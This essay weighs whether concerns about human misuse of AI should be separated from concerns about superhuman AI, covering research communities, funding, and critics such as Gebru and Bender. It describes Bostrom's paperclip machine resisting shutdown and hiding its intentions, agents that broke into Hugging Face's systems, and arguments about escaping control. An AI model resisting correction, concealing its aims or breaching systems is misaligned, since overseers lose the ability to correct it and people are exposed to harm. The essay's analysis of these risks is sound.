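# Whether to separate concerns about human misuse of AI from concerns about superhuman AI

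## The two concerns and how they came to be opposed

Worries about artificial intelligence (AI) come in two broad kinds. Human-conduct concerns are about what people and organisations do with AI now, including discrimination, surveillance, the abuse of workers, deception and false claims about what products can do. Superhuman-capability concerns are about AI systems that would outperform people at most tasks and could act against human interests beyond human control. Many people hold both, but since the mid-2010s a research community has formed around each, and members of the two have often quarrelled over which deserves attention. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe the quarrel as a struggle over scarce attention, preparedness and funding, and think it increasingly affects which risks governments and companies take up and which they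 sideline.

Software that many American judges use to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again raises a concern about human conduct. Crawford and Calo (2016), in *Nature*, cite a ProPublica investigation which found that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged by such software. The software was not superhuman. A company built and sold it, courts adopted it, and its workings stayed proprietary. Any remedy is therefore up to the company and the courts, who could test the product, disclose how it works, let defendants contest the score or stop using it.

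The stock example on the other side is a thought experiment made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Häggström (2024) explains in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. Engineers give a very capable machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Greater intelligence does not correct the goal, since on Bostrom's view almost any final goal can accompany any level of intelligence. Whatever its goal, the machine is more likely to reach it by staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping anyone from altering the goal. So it resists shutdown, hides its intentions until it is strong enough to prevail, and makes paperclips out of what people need to live. The harm, which nobody in the story intends, comes from a loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the system. Häggström concedes that the scenario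 is cartoonish and points doubtful readers to more realistic ones.

Older writing separated the two concerns by date, as "near-term" and "long-term" issues. Häggström wants to drop those labels because forecasts of the decisive breakthrough in AI, which were still decades out in 2021, had often shortened to single-digit years by 2024. The "near-term" label also fits poorly, because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary*. It is better to separate the concerns by the source of the harm than by its date.

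The word "misuse" causes confusion because it has two senses. In AI safety writing it usually means harm by malicious outsiders. In the University of Melbourne's *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, separates this kind of harm, by "bad actors" who turn AI to cybercrime, election interference or autonomous weapons, from the harm of large companies replacing most of their workers and the harm of AI itself taking over. Under this division, a company that replaces its staff with AI does harm but does not misuse AI. Critics of the industry use the word more widely, to cover the firms that build and sell AI. Crawford and Calo, for instance, complain that corporations are "relatively free to field test their AI systems on the public". In the wide sense, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool because of a false sales claim is a victim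 of misuse, even if no criminal was involved. A company can therefore publish a plan against misuse that covers hackers and fraudsters but not its own conduct.

### Two research communities

AI ethics is the research community centred on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of deployed systems. Bristow and colleagues trace it to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, the social science of how technologies arise and affect people. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) write in *Studying People to Study AI* that it gained momentum when deployed systems began to produce visible, documented harms.

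AI safety is the research community that works to make increasingly capable systems reliable and controllable, partly to prevent catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, begin its history with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. Both treated advanced AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this philosophical worry into engineering tasks: preventing side effects, reward gaming, dangerous exploration and failure in unfamiliar conditions, and supervising systems when human checking is scarce. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to diagnose failure as a badly specified objective, while AI ethics researchers tend to see a social system that encodes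 old inequities and spreads them further.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues trace the foundations of the AI safety community to the study of existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority). They say the community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

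The meaning of the term "AI safety" has also changed. David Krueger, a researcher and longtime member of the community, recalls in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that people adopted the term around 2015 to make work on existential risk respectable, by grouping it with tasks such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked, and some researchers then coined "AI existential safety" to undo the dilution. Krueger finds that "AI safety" is now used again as shorthand for existential safety, although it also covers a larger set of concerns. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the simplest definition, which counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk. Under that definition, the study of courtroom software would count as AI safety.

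The two communities publish in different places. AI ethics has two main conferences, both founded in 2018: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. To assemble a comparable body of work, they had to add the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, much of it preprints, to an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes this as a trade-off in which researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem and left behind academia's problems, but perhaps also some of its strengths. The newer International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds a conference that draws both groups, though Roytburg and Miller calculate that more than four in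 five research collaborations stay within one community.

Their money comes from different people too. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grantmakers and grant seekers, puts its AI safety giving at about $400 million in 2025, and lists $35 million from a fund financed by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both figures are best guesses from public information. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding for the field overtook philanthropy around 2023.

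Work on human conduct relies on older American foundations with broad social programmes. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* reports that ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar, pledged in 2025 to give $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. The first grants, listed in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, include $500,000 for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. One safety funder gave about four-fifths as much in a single year as the ten foundations pledged over five. The comparison is rough, since the pledge covers much besides research on AI harms and excludes spending by universities and public research councils, but it helps explain why ethics researchers speak of an imbalance.

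### From *Superintelligence* to the extinction statement

Yudkowsky was writing about AI as a global risk by 2008, but the idea reached a wide public only with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. The title refers to AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. That December, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described media "buzzing" over the book and over recent comments by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. It also reported a survey in which leading AI scientists strongly expected that machines would, at some time this century, be able to do most human professions about as well as a typical person.

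Crawford and Calo responded to this mood in October 2016. They had helped to organise four workshops for a White House report on AI, and were convinced afterwards that the field had a "blind spot". Hospitals, courts, banks and employers already relied on automated systems, but there was no agreed method for assessing the systems' sustained effects on human populations. Public debate meanwhile focused on hypothetical cases. The most discussed, they wrote, was a machine that comes to rule or destroy us, for which they cited Bostrom's book.

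Crawford and Calo gave an example of what they thought such debate missed. A machine-learning system for predicting which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia worked well in most situations, but it instructed doctors to send asthma patients home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who needed further care, which the system had learned from. To catch errors like this, which involved neither malice nor great intelligence, Crawford and Calo proposed a "social-systems analysis" that would follow a system's effects on everyone it touches, from conception through design and use to regulation. Their charge that fears about the future distract researchers from deployed systems is an early form of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to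 existential risk reduces attention to harms already occurring.

In December 2020 Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, after a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models that Gebru had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others. (Google's account was that Gebru had resigned.) Thousands of workers, researchers and academics signed a letter of support, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff in a memo quoted by SiliconANGLE (2021). Exactly a year after the dismissal, according to Bloomberg's *Timnit Gebru’s New Research Group Wants to Free AI*, Gebru announced an independent institute, DAIR, funded by Ford, MacArthur and other foundations. In DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute*, Gebru objected both to corporate conduct and to talk of superhuman machines,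 saying that AI "has been elevated to a superhuman level", which leads people to believe that it is inevitable and beyond their control. Bristow and colleagues report lasting resentment among ethics researchers that companies penalised people for raising present harms and later invested heavily in the concerns of AI safety, or at least professed to share them.

By 2022 the split was being covered in the general press. *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022), an article in Vox, contrasted teams working on AI ethics with teams working on "alignment". The ethics teams worried about privacy and about systems that refuse women the credit limits they would give equally qualified men. The alignment teams worried that methods of training and oversight would fail as systems grew more powerful. Piper also noted that the two often worked on similar problems. That November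 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was new to AI safety, told an audience in Texas that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, who repeats the remark, thinks it exaggerated but not baseless.

Two public documents then brought the quarrel into the news in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. The letter now looks like an attempt to hold the two concerns together. It raised propaganda and lost jobs as well as nonhuman minds that might replace us, called for liability for harm and watermarks on synthetic media,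 and cited *Stochastic Parrots* alongside *Superintelligence*. The attempt failed. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots* publicly objected, and other critics protested, as Bristow and colleagues recount, that the letter gave speculative risks too much room and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. In the same weeks Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that stopping dangerous AI might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) presented that line alongside the letter, and noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed.

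The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May, is a single sentence that places the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Some of those leaders signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. The accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) stated that people must address the harms already felt around the world. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks, but the statement mentions neither. It also required nothing specific of the executives who signed it, and critics suspected public relations or regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Support for the statement did not divide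 cleanly by camp. The signatories include Marian Rogers Croak, the head of Google's responsible AI centre, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the study of the divide with Gyevnár.

### What "splitting the debate" could mean

People who ask whether to split the debate may be asking whether the problems themselves, such as a biased risk score and an uncontrollable machine, have different causes and need different remedies. They may also be asking whether separate researchers, conferences and regulators should handle the two problems, or whether the two should compete for the same attention and money.

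A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Even if the problems differ, the same researchers might do well to work on both, because a method for finding out why a model gave an answer would help a defendant contest a score and help an engineer check a model for concealed aims. Specialists can also divide the work without being rivals, as heart surgeons and cancer surgeons do. Häggström accepts a division of labour but finds the antagonism strange in people who share a goal. Closely related problems can still compete for priority, since a regulator with one inspector and two products to inspect must choose between them. Ranking one concern above another does not mean dismissing the lower one. Hinton considers machines that replace us a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but adds that the latter need urgent action.

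Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make a similar separation, but start from how to bridge the divide. They distinguish between bridging problems, communities and worldviews. They argue only for bridging problems, and allow that merging the communities might be undesirable because a forced synthesis could weaken independent lines of inquiry.

Four positions have grown out of these disagreements. Some people put human conduct first, as Crawford and Calo did. They hold that the pressing danger is what institutions already do with AI, and that talk of superhuman machines distracts from it. Others hold that superhuman capability is a separate problem that needs its own experts and methods, because measures against human misconduct would not restrain a machine more capable than its makers. A third group, including Roytburg and Miller, holds that the two concerns complement each other and that researchers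 should pursue them together. Bristow and colleagues reject the division into two camps, arguing that views about AI vary along many dimensions that do not coincide.

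## The case for putting human conduct first

Emily Bender denies that people who worry about AI have split into two camps, because in Bender's view they were never together. Bender made this argument in a 2023 blog essay, excerpted by OODA Loop, after journalists had twice asked about an apparent "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. The essay distinguishes fears "inspired by fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs' going rogue" from research on harms that people were already doing in the name of AI. On this view, there is no rift to heal, and the only question is whether the fears deserve a place in policy. People who put human conduct first mostly answer that the fears deserve little or none.

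The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX urged a slowdown in AI development because they feared the tools would become too powerful too soon. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, and two days later Timnit Gebru objected on the news programme Democracy Now!

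These critics make four claims. First, harms come from what people and firms do, and talk of autonomous machines hides who is responsible. Second, descriptions of AI as very powerful are marketing, while real products often fail at their stated task. Third, talk of extinction takes attention and money away from people whom AI already harms. Fourth, such talk helps companies get special rules in place of liability under existing law. The critics usually present these claims as a single case, but some could be true while others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

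### Who answers for what a machine does

The pause letter of March 2023 cited *Stochastic Parrots* in its support, and the paper's listed authors replied within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are already present and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. In a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they endorsed several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help tell real media from synthetic. But they objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" turned the discussion towards imagined digital minds.

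Part of the argument is about language. Saying that a model "escaped" or "decided" makes the machine the subject of the sentence, so listeners are less likely to ask who trained, tested and released it. This objection applies even if the models are capable. Gebru told The Markup that if models have certain capabilities, people should describe them, but that calling the models intelligent lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems".

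Gebru applied it in 2026 to an incident that had frightened many people. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) recounts that in July, swarms of autonomous agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems. The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. In an October interview with the Chinese news outlet The Paper, republished by 东方财富网 (Eastmoney, 2026), Gebru said that OpenAI's researchers had trained models to exploit security holes and then tested them, and that the models did what they were trained to do. She said that proper isolation of the test environment would have kept them off the internet. She therefore thinks people should ask why the testers managed the environment so badly, and finds the story of a runaway superpower absurd.

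This convincingly answers the question of blame, but it does not make the incident less alarming, because isolation only matters for a model that can do damage outside its test environment. A firm that leaves a harmless program connected to the internet has hardly been negligent, so Gebru's charge against OpenAI is more serious the more capable the models were.

In the same interview, Gebru discusses a near miss at sea. According to the interviewer, who cited American press reports, a military AI system had mistaken an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. US forces were preparing to board when an officer discovered that the report was machine-generated and wrong. Gebru would hold the company responsible if it advertised the product misleadingly or pushed it for unsuitable uses, and would also blame the users who prepared a major action based on unverified intelligence.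 More fundamentally, Gebru thinks nobody should use such a system in military decisions without thorough validation. Gebru similarly worries that if a chatbot says something dangerous to a child, the company may argue that the statement was the chatbot's and not its own.

Barrett finds the same evasion in how chief executives talk. Altman and Amodei stress the danger of their technology, but speak as if they were only watching it approach and someone else had to prevent it. Ringer (2026), in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, accuses the companies of trying to launder responsibility for tools they created. The usual defence is that rivals would carry on if one company stopped. That is a reason to want common rules, but a company that continues for this reason has still made a choice and can be asked to defend it.

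### Great power as a sales claim

In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru complained that the industry's leaders do not discuss "faulty, unreliable systems" and are instead "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She explained how the threat of extinction works as marketing in a podcast interview, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). She described it as half of a message about a "machine god", which brings utopia if the right people control it and apocalypse if the wrong people do. Both halves present the product as immensely powerful and the speaker as the one who should build it. Gebru connects the recent warnings with the share listings that OpenAI and Anthropic had planned and the defence contracts they want.

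Bender thinks the marketing began with the name. *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article by Bender (2026), recounts how John McCarthy coined the term for a funding proposal he wrote with three colleagues. The name had to tie together diverse problems, appeal to funders and set the project apart from cybernetics, a neighbouring field led by Norbert Wiener. Today it covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, match faces and generate text. Bender argues that the shared name makes these separate systems look like a single thing that can learn anything. A court choosing a risk-scoring tool might then trust it more because an unrelated chatbot writes well.

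Bender also doubts the evidence for what the systems can do. Developers infer a general ability, such as reasoning, from scores on a finite set of test questions. Bender considers this inference unsupported unless somebody has a theory of how the system produces the right answers. A program can appear to solve even a task that makes no sense. If it does better than chance on photographs that supposedly show criminals and non-criminals, its makers can present it as able to detect criminality from a face.

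Ordinary products provide better evidence for the marketing claim than arguments about the nature of intelligence do. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Deborah Raji and colleagues criticized debates about AI, including many in AI ethics, for assuming that the products work. People who ask whether a hiring tool is fair, for example, are assuming that it can pick good workers. The researchers sorted known failures by cause. Some tools attempt an impossible task, some contain design or engineering mistakes, some break down in real use, and some never had the abilities the seller advertised. Judges can apply consumer protection and product liability law to many such failures without a theory of machine intelligence. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue more broadly in *The AI Con* (2025) that the promise of utopia and the fear of doom are two forms of the same hype.

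Gebru still defends the description of language models as stochastic parrots. On this view, a model strings together words that are likely to follow one another, without understanding them, so nobody can rely on its output even when it is true. Gebru told The Paper that the many additions since GPT-3, a model from 2020, have not changed the underlying mechanism, and cited the misidentified ship as proof. That error shows that a fluent system can be dangerously wrong, but not that such systems can do little. The strongest models of 2026 do hard intellectual work that many sceptics had thought beyond them. A system that is brilliant at mathematics may still fail at hospital triage, so the work of Raji and colleagues remains valuable whatever the best models can do. However, it does not establish how dangerous those models might become.

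The marketing claim is also about motives. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story the industry has imposed. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the fear is older than the companies and common outside them. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which could have cost him about $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and is not worried. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least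 a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

This is strong evidence that the executives did not invent the fear to sell software. It is a much weaker objection to critics who never said they did, since people can sincerely hold a belief that is also good for business. Lennard does not guess what the executives believe and argues only that their warnings are convenient. Gebru describes the belief as almost a secular religion, and recalls Musk explaining in 2015 that climate change would not kill every human but that AI could.

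Gebru is also unimpressed by expert opinion. Hinton once predicted that radiologists would be obsolete within five years, and Gebru argues that building learning machines does not make anyone an authority on human minds. That is a fair reason to distrust the survey's percentages, but it does not show that the true risk is small, because poor forecasters can underestimate a risk as well as overestimate it. Gebru also gives no credence to warnings from people who have left the AI companies, and asks them to publish papers, data and code for others to check. Gebru met much of that standard with *Stochastic Parrots*, a peer-reviewed paper, but it is harder to meet for someone whose evidence is an employer's secret.

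With the philosopher Émile Torres, Gebru has tried to explain where the belief comes from. Their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* is named after seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says that the acronym was a convenience, because Bostrom alone had ties to several of the movements and spelling out such connections for every person in the paper was unmanageable. Gebru's main interest was how eugenics, the programme of improving humanity by controlling who reproduces, influenced the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. This history cannot show that advanced AI is safe, because an idea's origins do not settle whether it is true. The paper also makes an engineering argument, which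 seems more useful and which a safety researcher could accept in full. Engineers normally test a product against its intended use, and nobody can write such a test for a system that is supposed to do everything.

### People already harmed

Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, objected to the 2023 pause letter on moral grounds. She told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, made a related argument in remarks that Belshaw reproduced in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She argued that AI systems already threaten or shape the lives of low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. In her view, waiting for a danger that also threatens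 the most privileged person in the world implies that harm to everyone else does not matter until then.

*Nature* took a similar line in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The journal's editors argued that talk of doomsday lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk and regulation, and leaves out people who know about AI's social effects. They added that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings the companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

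*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest version of the argument about scarce resources. Three of them are academics in Montreal and one, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google, so the view has support within the industry. They were responding to the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws each year, academics can consider only so many risks, and funders must choose, so making extinction a priority moves it ahead of AI's other harms, such as those to workers, privacy and cybersecurity, biased decisions, and misuse by authoritarian governments. They compare AI with an asteroid strike, which could end the species but which societies spend little on preventing, because it is improbable and other problems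 are pressing.

Richards and colleagues also argue that the size of the catastrophe should not override this. The usual way to weigh a risk is to multiply its harm by its probability. If the harm of extinction is treated as infinite, then any probability above zero makes extinction outrank every lesser problem. They liken this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell is infinitely bad. They suspect that most AI researchers do not accept the reasoning, since those researchers continue to work in the field and do not want governments to control it like nuclear weapons.

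The comparison weakens arguments that rely on infinite harm, but the case for taking extinction seriously does not need them. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. So the disagreement is about the probability. Richards and colleagues think it very low because a hostile AI would have to pass several "checkpoints" at which people could intervene. AI depends on people for energy, chips and maintenance, and would continue to do so until mining, shipping, power generation and chip manufacture were all automated. It also could not kill large numbers of people directly unless governments gave it control of weapons of mass destruction.

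A checkpoint protects people only if companies and armed forces stop there. To do so, they would have to notice the danger and give up something valuable, and people who put human conduct first have good reason to doubt that these institutions would. In Gebru's example of the merchant ship, an armed force used an unreliable system in its decisions when it should not have. The AI ethics community's pessimism about institutions is therefore a reason to doubt the optimism of Richards and colleagues about machines.

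Their conclusion is more moderate than their essay's title. They do not want research on existential risk to stop, and they expect some of it, such as methods for detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, to bring immediate benefits. They argue only that extinction by AI should not rank with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They add that limits on the open release of AI models make sense if the aim is to prevent a system from escaping human control, but could get in the way of rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies.

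Whether attention really moves in this way is a factual question. Lennard points out that the executives' warnings came just as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and campaigns to keep AI out of classrooms were having some success. Gebru lists other subjects that have dropped out of the conversation while people discuss whether machines should have rights, including water use, the taking of writers' and artists' work for training data, and the addictive effect of chatbots on children. Coincidence in time is weak evidence, and an anecdote from Barrett suggests that people can attend to both kinds of concern. At a meeting with their congresswoman in New Jersey that September, Barrett's neighbours asked about resource-hungry data centres and also about self-improving machines taking over the world. Experiments have found little sign that reading about extinction makes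 people care less about present harms, although Richards and colleagues are concerned with regulators, researchers and funders as well as the general public. Funding has been diverted only if donors who now pay for work on extinction would otherwise have paid for work on discrimination or labour, and some of them might have spent the money on something unrelated to AI.

### Special rules in place of existing law

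Gebru's main example of regulatory capture is the White House agreement of September 2026. In the interview with The Paper, Gebru called the agreement a performance and argued that fear leads to weak rules. In this account, a company announces that it has a dangerously powerful model and offers to police itself. Officials do not want a rival country or company to have such a model, so they avoid putting obstacles in the company's way. Gebru argues that the United States already had legal means of holding firms to account, and that the president has granted these firms the privilege of regulating themselves. On Democracy Now! Gebru said that they seek this privilege to avoid being held "liable through existing laws".

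Other critics mean something different by capture. In the version that Alexander sets out to refute, companies want strict rules, on the reasoning that if AI is too dangerous for ordinary firms, perhaps the law should allow only a few large, politically connected ones to build it. This version predicts that companies will lobby for licences that small competitors cannot obtain, while Gebru's predicts that they will lobby against any binding rules. Voluntary standards fit Gebru's version, since they exclude no competitor. The charge of capture cannot be tested if a critic applies it to both strict and lax proposals without saying what the company gains in each case.

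Whether Gebru's version of the charge is sound depends on what happens to existing liability. It is sound if a company proposes new safety rules in exchange for protection from lawsuits. But if the rules leave courts as free as before to award damages, they add to the company's obligations. People who fear powerful AI don't have to support the first kind of rule, and the 2023 pause letter called for liability for harm that AI causes.

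Some people who put human conduct first have less faith in existing law. In August 2026, Amba Kak, a co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, discussed a settlement in which Meta agreed to pay at least $12 billion. Prosecutors from 47 American states had accused the company of deliberately designing products that are addictive and harmful to children. In Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), Kak says that the settlement was the least Meta could do, but that fines and litigation come after the harm is done. Kak wants "rules of the road" that apply to the business model. If lawsuits come too late for social media, they will not be enough for AI products either, and the alternative to self-regulation has to include new law.

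New law needs inspectors, and Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Gebru doubts that they would be independent, and gives the example of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and has assessed the risk of their going out of control. Gebru says that METR's funders are effective altruists such as Jaan Tallinn, who led an early round of investment in Anthropic, and that the evaluators belong to the same social circle as the people they evaluate. Gebru would bring in experienced cybersecurity experts to examine the companies' security practices. These objections are a reason to choose different inspectors and pay them from another source, not to reject inspection.

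Gebru also distrusts the word "slowdown", because it implies that AI can develop in only one direction and that people can choose only the speed. Small organisations could instead build small models for particular tasks. Gebru's example in *Timnit Gebru*, an interview for *Scientific American* (Satyanarayana, 2026), is Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, which makes language-revival tools on a small budget. Gebru favours allowing enough time for thorough testing, but wonders whether the companies that build the largest models mean the same thing when they ask to slow down.

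### If the machines are as capable as their makers claim

Even if AI systems soon outperform people at most tasks, as their makers advertise, people would still be responsible for them, because companies would have chosen to train the systems and customers would have chosen to use them. The law has long dealt with property that acts by itself. In many countries, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does even if the keeper was careful, because a tiger has a will of its own. By the same reasoning, if a company says its product may act against the company's wishes, lawmakers have a reason to hold the company to a stricter standard.

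The fact that a person is responsible for a machine does not mean that a person can stop it. The engineers in Bostrom's story of the paperclip machine are entirely to blame for what follows, but knowing this helps nobody once the machine can resist being switched off. Liability works by making a company pay for harm, or by making it careful because it may have to pay. No company can pay for a catastrophe larger than everything it owns, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. People would therefore need ways to keep control of the machine as well as to hold its makers to account. Gebru's remedy for the break-in at Hugging Face, proper isolation of the test environment, is already a way to keep control.

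So the responsibility argument does not depend on the marketing argument, but the case for putting human conduct first does, because it assumes that machines will stay too weak to add a serious danger of their own. The warning about capture holds even if machines become dangerous, since a firm with a dangerous product has as much to gain from friendly rules as a firm with a useless one. The complaint about attention would be weaker in that case, because time spent on a real danger is not wasted, even if somebody else goes without help as a result.

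Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, said in 2026 that he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons and still ranks extinction as the greater concern. His ranking is not evidence of how likely extinction is, but someone who quit over what a company was doing with AI can hardly be accused of using extinction as an excuse to ignore such conduct.

Kelsey Piper, who described the two factions for Vox in 2022, answers that the list of "real" harms keeps growing. It now includes autonomous weapons and swarms of AI agents, and Piper argues that AI capable of improving itself would make these worse. Critics can correctly reply that people still build the weapons and release the agents. But Piper's point is that policy will always lag behind the technology if a danger gets attention only after it has hurt somebody. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept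 that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have selfish reasons for their warnings, but think that dismissing the danger for that reason could be catastrophic.

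## The case for treating superhuman capability as a separate problem

Those who want a separate agenda for superhuman capability doubt that the authorities would have a chance to compensate victims and tighten the rules if policy came too late, as they can with other harms. They also think that the danger could come from goals nobody meant the machine to have, and that controlling such a machine is a different technical job from removing bias from a product. They worry that "safety" now covers so much that work on the worst outcome can be overlooked.

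Geoffrey Hinton's distinction between misuse by bad actors and a takeover by AI itself is based on cause. When he predicted in 2025 that rich people would use AI to replace workers, he blamed the capitalist system rather than AI (Fortune, 2026).

Hinton also thinks each problem needs its own solution (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). Publishers might defeat fake videos by signing authentic ones, much as early printers put their names on their books, but signatures would not restrain a machine that sought power for itself. To control such a machine, he suggests giving AI a "maternal instinct", because a baby's control over its mother is the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Nobody yet knows how to build such an instinct, so this is more a research proposal than a solution. He told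 Zhao (2025) that misuse is the more urgent problem, but that he sees his own mission as warning that machines may take control.

### No second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the most uncompromising version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI, people will by default lose control of it, and that this will threaten humanity's survival. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, MIRI is deliberately blunt because it thinks the public is sick of cautious language and might act if somebody put the case plainly.

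Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". His later essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* explains the idea with space probes. In 1982, after six years on Mars, the Viking 1 lander's battery was wearing out. Its designers had built it to accept new software by radio so that engineers could fix problems from Earth. Engineers sent an update for the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. This cut the radio link they needed to fix the error, and they never regained contact. A plan to retrain or switch off a misbehaving AI has the same weakness, since it works only if the failure leaves people able to do so.

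NASA lost the Mars Observer probe after an eleven-month flight. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had most probably leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics and had earlier probes to learn from, but tests on Earth could not exactly reproduce eleven months of weightlessness. AI developers understand their models far less well than those engineers understood their probe, so Yudkowsky expects them to do worse.

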